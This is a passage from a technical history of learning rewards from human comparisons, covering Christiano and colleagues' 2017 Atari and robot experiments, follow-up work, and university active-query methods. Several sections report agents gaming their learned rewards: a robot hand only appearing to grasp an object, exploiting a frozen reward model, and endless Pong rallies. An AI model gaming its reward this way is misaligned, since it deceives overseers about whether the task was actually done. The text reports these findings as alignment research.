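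People can provide such intermediate rewards deliberately. In the Ant task, a four-legged robot has to move to the right. Christiano and colleagues asked people to put standing upright first and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The human answers clearly outperformed the program's. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. Part of the advantage therefore came from the researchers' instructions rather than the contractors' own judgement.

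### Seven Atari games

The games were harder. The agent had to learn from pixels, and people made 5,500 comparisons per game. With comparisons by the program, results varied widely:

| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never equal, but a substantial improvement over the untrained agent |
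| Enduro | Hard to learn with either |

On most games, training on human answers worked about as well as training on the program's answers, or slightly worse. The results were often similar to those from 40 per cent fewer of the program's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the shortfall came from errors, disagreements between contractors and uneven working hours, which could concentrate the answers on a few stages of training. Again, each human result comes from one run, while the others are averages of three.

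In the racing game Enduro, the player scores by overtaking other cars. An agent that acts at random seldom overtakes, so it rarely discovers what earns points, and the program's comparisons did not solve this problem. People, however, tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards passing another. With their answers, an agent using the A2C algorithm outperformed an A2C agent trained on the true reward. It only matched published results for DQN, another reinforcement learning algorithm, so human feedback made up for a weakness of A2C.

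The agent failed most clearly on Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. With human answers, it never learned to clear the first level. Short clips of Qbert can be confusing, which may have made them hard to judge. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, named both Qbert and Breakout as games on which the system "failed to work at all". The agent did better on Breakout with the program's answers, scoring 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

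### The backflip and other new behaviours

None of these tasks needed human feedback, since each already had a reward function. To test the method on goals without one, the researchers taught agents three new behaviours and gave the feedback themselves.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the movement after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It rewarded backward rotation and gave extra credit for height, among other things. The resulting flip worked but looked much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

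For the other two behaviours, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent learned to drive level with other cars in Enduro from about 1,300. The Enduro agent kept level for much of the time, but changes in the background disrupted this. Nobody had a score for any of these behaviours, so the evidence is videos and the researchers' own descriptions.

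OpenAI also reported that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A true reward would have exposed this failure, but the hand's reward came from human comparisons, which depended on what looked right to the person watching. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

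### Training without parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of the system at a time and retrained it, with a program giving the answers. In the most important test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout.

In Pong, this version sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. The agent then kept returning the ball in the same way, in rallies that could go on indefinitely. Its reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. Leike and colleagues explained that when feedback stops early, the agent later reaches situations that nobody has judged. If the reward model overestimates the reward there, the agent learns to seek those situations out. With continuing feedback, people see clips of the new behaviour and their answers can correct the estimate.

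Another test replaced the robots' clips with single moments. People would have had to make many more comparisons to get equally good results. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so cutting clips below one or two seconds saved hardly any effort. For longer clips, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest length for which this was true.

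Unexpectedly, choosing queries by disagreement within the ensemble of reward networks sometimes made the agent worse than choosing them at random. Later work has not settled when the technique helps. Rahtz's early experiments suggested that training succeeded more often with random clips. Rahtz wondered whether the networks disagree most about unusual situations, so that people spend too little time on common ones. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because it did no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates.

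However, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that choosing queries by uncertainty beat choosing them at random on a four-legged walking task in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tests from Berkeley. They used a newer training algorithm, which may account for part of the difference. *LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from asking about the most uncertain pairs and finds that the amount of behaviour each query covers matters more. Disagreement within an ensemble is still the most common uncertainty-based rule for choosing queries, according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026).

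Other refinements were not essential either, at least for easier tasks. Rahtz's version had no ensemble, no adjustable penalty on the weights and no allowance for random answers, and it asked questions at a constant rate. It still learned to play Pong from a program's comparisons and to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human ones. Lee and colleagues found no large gain from asking more questions early in training.

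### The price of labels and computing

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25, based on about a day of training on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card at about $700 a month. Making 5,000 comparisons took a person about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, they concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

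The estimate for labels is somewhat optimistic. Ibarz and colleagues later assumed 750 answers an hour, and at that rate 5,000 answers would cost about $48. The estimate also leaves out the failed runs before a successful one. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz described eight months of work as a side project and about $850 of computing. Settings that had seemed reliable on the simplest test, moving a dot to the centre of a square, succeeded in only one of three repeated runs. Given this instability, repeated runs might have produced quite different human-feedback curves.

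### Adding demonstrations

Comparing clips is of little use if they all show the same aimless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, an untrained agent hardly ever scores, so most comparisons end in a tie. Ibarz and colleagues identified this as one of two problems with the 2017 method. The other was that a person conveys only a few hundred bits of information an hour by comparing clips.

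They solved this by starting with demonstrations. An expert game tester played three to nine rounds of each of nine Atari games, and the agent first learned to imitate this play. It then trained on a reward model as before, but with an algorithm based on DQN, which estimates the value of each action. In some experiments, the system also generated comparisons automatically, pairing the agent's early clips with the expert's and recording the expert's as better.

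Combining demonstrations with only about 1,000 comparisons outperformed pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress. But in Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the agent could drive better than the expert it was imitating.

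Ibarz and colleagues also ran their algorithm without demonstrations, which shows how much the 2017 results had depended on the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. A program gave the answers in both cases:

| Game | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | 2017 agent, 5,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
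| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The extra comparisons can hardly explain a difference as large as the one in Enduro, where DQN still scored 1,400 with 3,400 comparisons. The comparisons contained enough information to learn the game, but A2C did not find the preferred behaviour.

A comparison records which of two clips is better but not by how much, and this limited the agent in Seaquest. The player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, collects divers and has to surface before its air runs out. Bringing divers to the surface earns far more than shooting, but comparing rewards of 10 and 100 gives the same answer as comparing 10 and 11. The agent never learned to surface. With demonstrations and automatic comparisons it scored about 500, while an agent with the same demonstrations and the true reward scored 12,400.

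Most of these experiments again used a program in place of a person, and one reviewer at NIPS (2018) worried that the program might simply be passing the game's reward to the agent. When contractors gave the answers, results were similar in most games, better in BeamRider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, people favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent could sometimes gain by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit after the restart. Montezuma's Revenge does not punish deaths, but people marked down every one, and the agent became passive. Labelling mistakes also did more damage in this game than in most others.

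### Exploiting a frozen reward model

The Pong rallies had resulted from feedback that covered only early behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model becomes safe to maximise once the feedback covers a full training run. They took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly gave a high score. Nobody had compared that behaviour, because the original agent had never explored it far enough.

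When feedback continued during training, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation. Once the faulty behaviour became common, it appeared in the clips being compared, and the answers corrected the reward model. InstructGPT's later training was closer to the frozen-model setup, because Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons before reinforcement learning began.

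## What the 2017 method took from earlier work and what it added

Christiano and colleagues began their review of earlier research with ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from people's ratings or rankings. They also listed work on preferences in other fields, such as Picbreeder, a project in which people evolve pictures together online. They named more specific predecessors for the individual parts of their method.

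| Part | Earlier work | What stayed the same | What changed | How they described the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall loop | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 and 2014 | Learn a score from comparisons, improve the policy, compare again | A neural reward model, and all steps running at once | "the same basic approach" |
| Comparing short runs | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | A person picks the better of two short runs | The runs start in different states, and the answers train a reward model | "closely follows" |
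| Choosing queries | Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Ask where the reward model is uncertain | Comparisons instead of ratings, three neural networks instead of a Gaussian process | "similar to" |
| Choice model | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Shepard | The formula | A network supplies the scores, with an allowance for random answers | "follows the Bradley-Terry model" |
| Policy training | TRPO (2015) and A2C (2016) | The algorithms and nearly all their settings | The reward comes from a model that keeps changing | "a traditional reinforcement learning problem" |

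### The loop and the short clips

Akrour and colleagues already used neural networks as policies, though small ones, with 37 adjustable weights for the mountain car and 397 for the cancer treatment. But they estimated the return with a weighted sum of features, which Christiano and colleagues replaced with a neural network.

Training a policy on a learned score was also less routine than the table suggests. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning algorithms for the grid and the cartpole. On the bicycle task, which had only four state variables, the first algorithm they tried failed to produce a decent policy from the estimated utility. They blamed the way the algorithm measured errors and switched to CMA-ES, a general-purpose search method they had earlier used as a comparison for APRIL.

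The idea of judging short runs comes from Wilson and colleagues. They objected that the French team's 2011 method needed runs long enough to show how much time a policy spends in each state. Their own method instead needed sensible starting states for the simulator. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that this fails when a state has many dimensions, because an agent may never be able to reach a state picked at random. They cut their clips from the agent's recorded behaviour, so they did not need to reset the simulator to a chosen state.

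They also doubted that the 2012 method would work on complex tasks or with real people, because a program had given all the answers in its experiments. Their criticism concerned the evidence, and they kept the idea of using short clips.

### Asking where the model is uncertain

Daniel and colleagues had an expert rate a robot hand's grasps on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. The system requested a rating only if the standard deviation of its predicted reward was more than three times the estimated standard deviation of the noise in the ratings. Each trial had 150 grasps. The expert rated six in the first trial and twelve in the second. In the third, a thumb joint failed and the robot had to find a different grip. The reward model had no data on such grips, and the number of ratings rose to 27.

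The earlier work used uncertainty to choose both what to ask and how often. The 2017 method uses it only to choose which pairs of clips a person sees, because a schedule sets the number of questions in advance.

The two teams also disagreed about the form of the feedback. Daniel and colleagues argued that a comparison conveys only one bit of information, whereas psychological experiments had found that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging a stimulus that varies in one respect. A rating at the top of that range conveys about as much information as four comparisons. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than ratings. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so four would take at most 20 seconds.

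Both methods also continue asking questions throughout training, an idea for which the 2017 paper gives Daniel and colleagues no specific credit. Daniel and colleagues had already warned in print that a reward model built only on an untrained policy's behaviour would have no examples of good attempts, so the policy and the reward model had to develop together. The Pong agent that returned the ball endlessly was an example of what happens otherwise. Christiano and colleagues added measurements of the damage on a range of tasks.

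### The formula and the training algorithm

Christiano and colleagues used an older formula for their choice model, so this part of the method required little invention. Akrour and colleagues had considered the same formula, under the names of Luce and Shepard, but preferred their own threshold model because its one setting, measured in units of utility, is easier to interpret.

The 2017 method left the reinforcement learning algorithms almost unchanged. It adjusted only one setting, TRPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its actions. TRPO normally explores enough because it limits the size of each update, but this may not be sufficient when the reward is changing. The method also rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites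 a 2016 paper by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon on imitation learning as evidence that policy gradient algorithms can work with a changing reward.

### How far the claim of scale holds

Christiano and colleagues described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and learning much more complex behaviour. They had set four requirements for a method. It should handle tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it, accept non-expert teachers, scale to large problems and use little feedback. Wilson and colleagues had given the first requirement as their own motivation, Knox and Stone had worked with trainers who could not program, and APRIL had needed only a couple of dozen answers. Earlier work had not met the requirement to scale to large problems.

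Even so, neural reward functions already existed. Christiano and colleagues described their work as part of a recent trend and cited, among others, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, who had combined deep networks with inverse reinforcement learning in 2016 to learn from demonstrations. But none of the three comparison or rating methods in the table had trained a deep network on a reward learned from people.

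The paper also claims that its experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the French ones but less than ten times the human time. The first figure is about right. The 700 comparisons for a simulated robot were about 47 times the 15 for the French bicycle task, and the 5,500 for an Atari game were about 183 times the 30 for the French grid task.

The claim about time is harder to check, because a program answered in most of the French experiments and nobody timed it. The time can be estimated for the bicycle, since Wilson and colleagues equated 300 steps with a few seconds of riding. If that means three seconds, a full ride of 30,000 steps lasts five minutes, and watching 15 rides takes 75 minutes. Five hours of judging Atari clips is only four times as long. But unsuccessful riders usually fell within 300 steps, so a real session would have been shorter. Akrour and colleagues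 also wrote that the Nao robot could learn simple behaviours in "a matter of minutes". If that means ten minutes, an hour of judging clips of a simulated robot is six times as long, and five hours of Atari is thirty times as long. The claim is therefore plausible for the robots but doubtful for the games.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that a separate reward model reduces the need for human interaction by a factor of roughly 1,000, but this figure depends on what one counts. In an Atari experiment, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips covered 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, a reduction by a factor of about 180. Counting answers instead of steps gives one answer for about every 9,000 steps. Both reductions are large enough to support the main point, that people could train a deep reinforcement learning agent with a practical amount of human feedback.

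### The safety argument

The French team turned to comparisons because nobody could write a reward for a single robot in a swarm. Christiano and colleagues had the same practical problem but linked it to a concern that the objectives of much more powerful systems might conflict with human values. Their introduction cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an article by Stuart Russell on this concern, along with a paper co-written by Christiano and Amodei.

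*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It listed five research problems. Two of them, side effects and reward hacking, come from giving a system the wrong objective, and another arises when the right objective is impractical to check often. One way to study this last problem is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward for only a small part of its experience but has to do well on all of it. A reward model can fill in the missing rewards, as it does in the 2017 method.

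Christiano had also proposed "approval-directed" agents before joining OpenAI. Such an agent predicts the rating a human overseer would give each possible action after long thought, then takes the highest-rated action. He hoped it would fail less severely than a machine given a goal. If the overseer rated carelessly, the agent would serve its users poorly instead of working against them.

In one version of the proposal, the overseer rates some past actions and the agent learns to predict the ratings of the others. This version resembles TAMER more than the 2017 method because the overseer judges one action at a time and must consider its long-term consequences. The 2017 agents maximise the sum of predicted rewards over many steps, so they pursue a goal, although a learned one. Christiano's proposal can explain the decision to train on human judgement, but it does not include the paired clips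 or the reward model's formula.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, is another possible theoretical source. It describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at first what that reward is. The human's best strategy may be to teach the robot, even if this means performing the task less well than they could alone. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could count as a special case of this game in which the human is only allowed to state preferences. But the Bradley–Terry formula models a person as reporting which clip is better, not as choosing an answer for its effect on the learner. The game is a way to interpret the method, and none of the method's five parts depends on it.

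The safety argument helps explain why the project concentrated on cost. As Christiano remembers it, most machine learning researchers before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. Christiano wanted to remove this objection and then study more ambitious methods, in which AI systems would help people judge. The original idea was to use only a program's answers, but Amodei, Christiano's manager, argued that real human feedback would be more convincing. These recollections date from several years later, but they fit the paper, which compares the cost of labelling with the cost of computing.

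Leike, Martic and Legg, the project's DeepMind researchers, later developed the method into a research programme with others in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). To create agents that behave as their users intend, they proposed learning a reward function from the user and then training an agent to maximise it, which turned the two halves of the 2017 method into a general plan for AI safety.

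### People who connect the work

Christiano and colleagues thanked nine people for reading drafts, none of whom had co-written the papers by Akrour, Wilson or Daniel listed in the table. Among the nine, Pietquin and Piot had done the most closely related work, a 2016 paper on learning rewards from scores. Both also co-wrote a 2017 DeepMind paper on learning from demonstrations. DeepMind therefore had access to people who had studied learned rewards before the project, but they belonged to a different group from the one that developed APRIL.

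Another reader, Owain Evans, had written a 2016 workshop paper with David Krueger, Leike and John Salvatier about agents that are penalized each time they observe their reward. Christiano and colleagues cited it alongside APRIL when describing the ideal way to choose queries. Leike had thus studied how to use feedback sparingly before the 2017 paper, in research that did not involve comparing clips.

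The link is more direct for policy training. Some of what OpenAI took from universities came with the people it hired. John Schulman developed TRPO at Berkeley with Abbeel and others, and had moved to OpenAI by the time *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. That paper lists Christiano at Berkeley. Filan (2021), introducing him in a podcast interview, said he completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI.

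The credited university groups were in contact with one another. Jan Peters, a co-author of the 2014 paper by Daniel and colleagues, later worked with Akrour at Darmstadt. Wilson and colleagues cited the French team's first paper, the French team cited them back, and Daniel and colleagues cited the French work too. Anyone who found one of these papers could have found the others in a few steps, so the 2017 paper could cite them all without long familiarity with the field behind it.

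### Inheritance, coincidence or engineering

The OpenAI–DeepMind team may have started from the university methods and expanded them. The strongest evidence is the team's statement that its way of collecting feedback "closely follows" that of Wilson and colleagues, because both methods share the specific choice of paired short runs. The credit to Akrour and colleagues is weaker evidence. The team could have described its algorithm as following "the same basic approach" as theirs because it copied that approach, or because it noticed the resemblance afterwards.

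The team may also have reached the general idea through safety research and found the university work later. Christiano's approval-directed agents and Leike's work on costly rewards both make this plausible. Predicting what a person would approve of is close to fitting a model to that person's answers. But such a team would have cited much the same work as one that began with the French papers. The published text shows what the researchers had read by 2017, but not when they read it or what they had already built.

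The third explanation avoids this problem because it concerns what the team achieved, not where the idea came from. Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had considered the basic approach before, and that their challenge was to scale it up. The comparison of the parts supports their account, because each part had a close precedent by 2016, but none of the credited work had successfully combined them on tasks with dozens of joints or a screen full of pixels.

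The engineering involved more than larger computers. Daniel and colleagues had to decide in advance that fingertip forces mattered in a grasp, so their expert could teach only distinctions that showed up in those forces. The OpenAI–DeepMind researchers used a network that learned its own features, so they could teach a backflip without first deciding which measurements made one backflip better than another.

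## Choosing which comparison to ask for in university robotics

OpenAI and DeepMind replaced hand-made features with neural networks, but many university roboticists kept the features. A reward with four or five adjustable weights can express less than a neural network, but an algorithm can estimate which weights still fit a person's answers and then work out which question would narrow them down most. This matters for a robot that has to learn one owner's preferences, since few owners would answer thousands of questions.

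Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley applied this idea to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Anca Dragan had also co-written the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning that Christiano and colleagues cited. The driving paper builds on label ranking, the technique behind action ranking at Marburg and Darmstadt. A 2018 follow-up cites the French team, Fürnkranz and colleagues, and Wilson and colleagues, so this line of research also drew on the older university work.

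### Removing possible weights

The reward of a drive is a weighted sum of its features. Doubling every weight doesn't change which of two drives has the higher reward, so the method restricts the weights to a ball of radius 1. With two features, the ball is a disc, and at first every point in it is equally likely.

Suppose the features are the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Drive A has a speed of 7 and a distance of 3, and drive B has 5 for both. A scores 7w₁ + 3w₂ and B scores 5w₁ + 5w₂, so A is better whenever w₁ is larger than w₂. The line w₁ = w₂ runs through the centre of the disc, so a reliable answer rules out half of the possible weights. A second question can halve the remainder by testing a line at right angles to the first. Ten answers that each halved what was left would leave 1/1,024 of the disc.

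Because people make mistakes, the method lowers the probability of weights that conflict with the person's answer instead of ruling them out. It multiplies their probability by exp(−d), where d is how much higher the rejected drive scores under those weights. Suppose the person chooses A. The weights (0.3, 0.6) give B a score 0.6 higher than A's, so they keep 55 per cent of their probability. The weights (−0.6, 0.6) give B a score 2.4 higher, so they keep only 9 per cent. The total probability lost is called the "volume removed".

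To choose a question, the algorithm looks for the pair of drives with the largest value of

min(average of [1 − P(A preferred)], average of [1 − P(B preferred)])

where both averages cover the remaining weights. Taking the smaller value ensures a useful reduction whichever drive the person picks. The algorithm does not select the pair from a list. It adjusts the starting positions, the other car's movements and both drives until the value stops rising, so it can stage situations that ordinary driving data rarely contain.

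Choosing one question at a time may not give the best sequence. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the Berkeley thesis that includes this work, proves that, ignoring sampling and search errors, the method removes at least 95 per cent as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks about three times as many questions.

### The driving experiments

The simulated car had five features, which covered staying on the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading and avoiding another car. A program with hidden weights answered the questions. The researchers compared their method with two others. One picked random scenarios and showed the best drives under two plausible sets of weights. The other searched a ready-made set of questions. The new method came significantly closer to the hidden weights than either of these, and was close to them after 200 questions.

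Building questions from scratch helped because the questions had to use drives that the car could physically perform. When the researchers dropped this requirement and compared bare feature values, a ready-made set of questions worked just as well, although choosing actively from it still helped.

In the user study, each person answered ten questions, and learning began from a reference set of weights. People then rated drives based on their learned weights, slightly altered weights and greatly altered weights, and preferred those based on the learned weights. But most people ended up with very similar weights, so Sadigh concluded that the study did not show personalisation, and attributed this to the limited features and simulator. The shared starting point and the small number of answers may also have kept the weights similar.

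### Ten questions at a time

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) measured the average time to find each question as 79.2 seconds for driving and 188.9 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. At the driving rate, a person answering 150 questions would wait more than three hours.

They solved this at Stanford by having the algorithm choose ten questions at once. It scores 500,000 random pairs of runs and keeps the 200 with the most uncertain answers. Taking the top ten would produce near-duplicates, so the best of the four selection methods, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one until ten remain.

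Batching reduced the average time per question for driving to 5.5 seconds, or about 14 minutes for 150 questions. The comparison somewhat favours batches, because they drew on a ready-made set of questions while the older method searched from scratch. In a test on a simple linear system, batches needed more answers than choosing one question at a time but fewer than random selection.

Ten people then answered 150 questions generated by this method for driving and for a robot that tosses a ball towards two baskets. The learned driving became sensible after about 70 answers. This time, people's preferences visibly differed. Three people wanted the ball in the red basket, while others wanted it in the green one. In the driving task, one person preferred a collision to leaving the road.

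### Questions that people can answer

Volume removal is flawed because its formula makes two identical runs an optimal query, as *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved. The average of 1 − P(A preferred) is the predicted chance that the person chooses B, so the criterion favours pairs for which both answers are equally likely. Two identical runs meet this condition perfectly. The method had worked in practice because its search usually stopped at some other pair.

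Even when the runs differ, the difference may be too small to notice. In one example, a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the preferred one. Volume removal splits the range in the middle and asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

Bıyık and colleagues replaced it with information gain:

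information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

The second term is high when a person with known preferences would still find the choice difficult. The table applies both criteria to two equally likely sets of weights. One bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

| Pair of runs | Chance of choosing A under first weights | Chance of choosing A under second weights | Volume removal | Information gain |
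|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Slightly different | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.12 bits |
| Clearly different | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| A better under both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 bits |

Volume removal cannot distinguish between the first three pairs, whereas information gain picks the third. Like information gain, the expected belief change measure that Wilson and colleagues used in 2012 gives identical runs a score of zero.

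In a user study, 15 people answered questions in two simulations and 12 did so with a Fetch robot, which has a mobile base and an arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In both simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, such as one for the person's time, the robot should stop once no available question has an information gain above its penalty. Both the gain and the stopping point depend on how well the choice formula describes the person answering.

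### Ranking demonstrations once

Other university researchers stopped asking people questions during training. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, objected that the 2017 OpenAI–DeepMind method needed thousands of labels and constant supervision. Their method, T-REX, developed at the University of Texas at Austin and the Japanese company Preferred Networks, needs only a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which can be poor.

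For most Atari games, T-REX cut 12 ranked playthroughs into 6,000 pairs of short clips and, in each pair, labelled the clip from the better playthrough as preferred. Some labels are wrong, because a good playthrough can contain a bad stretch, but the method produces many training examples from few rankings. T-REX then trained a neural reward model with the same formula and loss as the 2017 method, and used that reward to train a policy.

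| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, but the scores overstate how well it learned the goal. In Qbert, its reward model predicted the true score poorly, and the agent had learned to lure an enemy off the edge again and again. In Pong, the reward model came to reward long games without a clear winner, much as happened with the 2017 agent whose feedback had stopped early.

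The demonstrations in the table came from partly trained agents and were ranked by their true scores. When online workers compared pairs of demonstrations instead, the majority chose the better one only 63 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. A single round of human ranking can therefore be enough for some tasks, but it cannot correct errors that appear later in training.

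### The company reward model at Berkeley

Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel still asked for comparisons during training but made better use of the answers. Their method, *PEBBLE* (2021), combined the 2017 reward model with two changes to how the agent learns.

Before anyone compares clips, the agent practises reaching as many different situations as possible. The first clips then show varied, coherent behaviour, which is easier to compare than random movements. Ibarz and colleagues had solved the same problem with expert demonstrations.

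The second change is off-policy learning, in which the agent stores its experience and keeps learning from it after its policy has changed. The algorithms used in 2017 learn only from recent behaviour. When the reward is also learned, the stored rewards come from an outdated model. A step that the original model scored 0.2 might score 0.7 under the latest one, so the agent would learn from inconsistent rewards. *PEBBLE* therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes.

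Lee and colleagues then tested PEBBLE on B-Pref against an updated version of the 2017 method. Both methods had the same initial practice and chose queries by disagreement. PEBBLE did better on most of the walking and robot-arm tasks, with especially large gains on the arm tasks.

Most earlier tests had used a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. B-Pref added five less perfect simulated teachers:

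- One chooses randomly according to the Bradley–Terry formula.
- One gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time.
- One skips pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.
- One declares a tie when the rewards are close.
- One pays more attention to the end of a clip, so that a reward ten steps before the end counts only 35 per cent as much as one at the end.

Wrong answers often caused poor performance in both methods, but ties and skipped questions did not. On the four-legged walking task, ties and skipped questions led to better results than answers from the perfect teacher. A forced choice between two nearly equal clips trains the reward model to rate one higher when the difference hardly matters.

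The benefit of active queries depended on the selection rule. On the four-legged task, asking about uncertain pairs worked best, whether an ensemble or a single model estimated the uncertainty. Choosing pairs to cover the widest range of behaviour was slower and no better than random choice.

The uncertainty-based rules also produced more ties than the other rules, yet the agent earned higher returns with them. The simulated teacher could recognise and report a tie, but a person who has to pick one of the clips might answer at random, so this result does not necessarily contradict the case for easy questions. The detailed comparison of rules covered only one task, so it does not establish a general advantage.

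### Robot preference learning in 2026

The Berkeley and Stanford approach is still in use. *CRED* (2026) assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features and updates a probability distribution over the weights after each answer. It considers robots that must learn which terrain is acceptable for deliveries.

Recent work has also made questions more specific. A robot can identify which features a person's earlier teaching covered poorly. Previous methods asked the person to teach those features again, but *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) directs comparisons at them and explains to the person what to look for. In simulation, targeting the questions beat standard active learning by up to 30.8 per cent when there were few questions. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

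In *SPEAR* (2026), a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, replaces the person who compares runs of a robot arm. Each query takes computing time, and the model sometimes gives no answer. *SPEAR* therefore predicts whether the model can tell two runs apart and gives less weight to pairs the model probably cannot judge. Bıyık and colleagues had proposed the same compromise between informative and answerable questions for human teachers.

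### Why language models mostly went without

Active queries are less useful to a company that trains a language model. A personal robot learns from one individual, so the only way to reduce that person's effort is to ask fewer or better questions. A company can hire more people and have them answer different questions at the same time. Bıyık and Sadigh noted that a batch of questions can be answered in parallel if the aim is not to learn one person's preferences. This approach suited InstructGPT, whose developers pooled many people's judgements and collected most of them before reinforcement learning began.

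Uncertainty is also much harder to calculate for a large neural network than for five weights. Bıyık and Sadigh could represent the possible weights with 1,000 samples. An ensemble is a rough substitute, but it requires several copies of the reward model, which takes a lot of computing power when each copy is a large language model. OpenAI and DeepMind had little reason to use one, since choosing comparisons by disagreement had sometimes done worse than random choice in their own experiments.

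Random questions are probably more useful for language models, too. Two random drives may not differ in any way a person cares about, but two answers to the same prompt usually differ in content or wording that a reader can judge. A large set of ordinary comparisons can also be used to train later reward models, while questions chosen to resolve one model's uncertainty may be less useful for the next.

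## Learning from human ratings in translation, dialogue and summarisation

Language researchers began with ratings of single outputs rather than comparisons, because users of online translation services usually see only one translation. The researchers wanted to train translation systems without reference translations, which skilled people have to write by hand. A rating takes only a moment, but it doesn't show where the mistakes are or what a better translation would look like.

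### One translation, one score

Artem Sokolov and Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University and Tanguy Urvoy of the French company Orange named this problem bandit structured prediction in their 2016 paper *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*. The system outputs a whole structure, such as a sentence, and receives bandit feedback, a judgement of the one output it showed.

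The system describes every possible translation with a list of features and uses a set of weights to turn them into probabilities. It draws one translation according to these probabilities, receives a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1, and updates the weights:

new weights = old weights − step size × loss × (features of the translation shown − average features)

The average covers all possible translations, each counted according to its probability.

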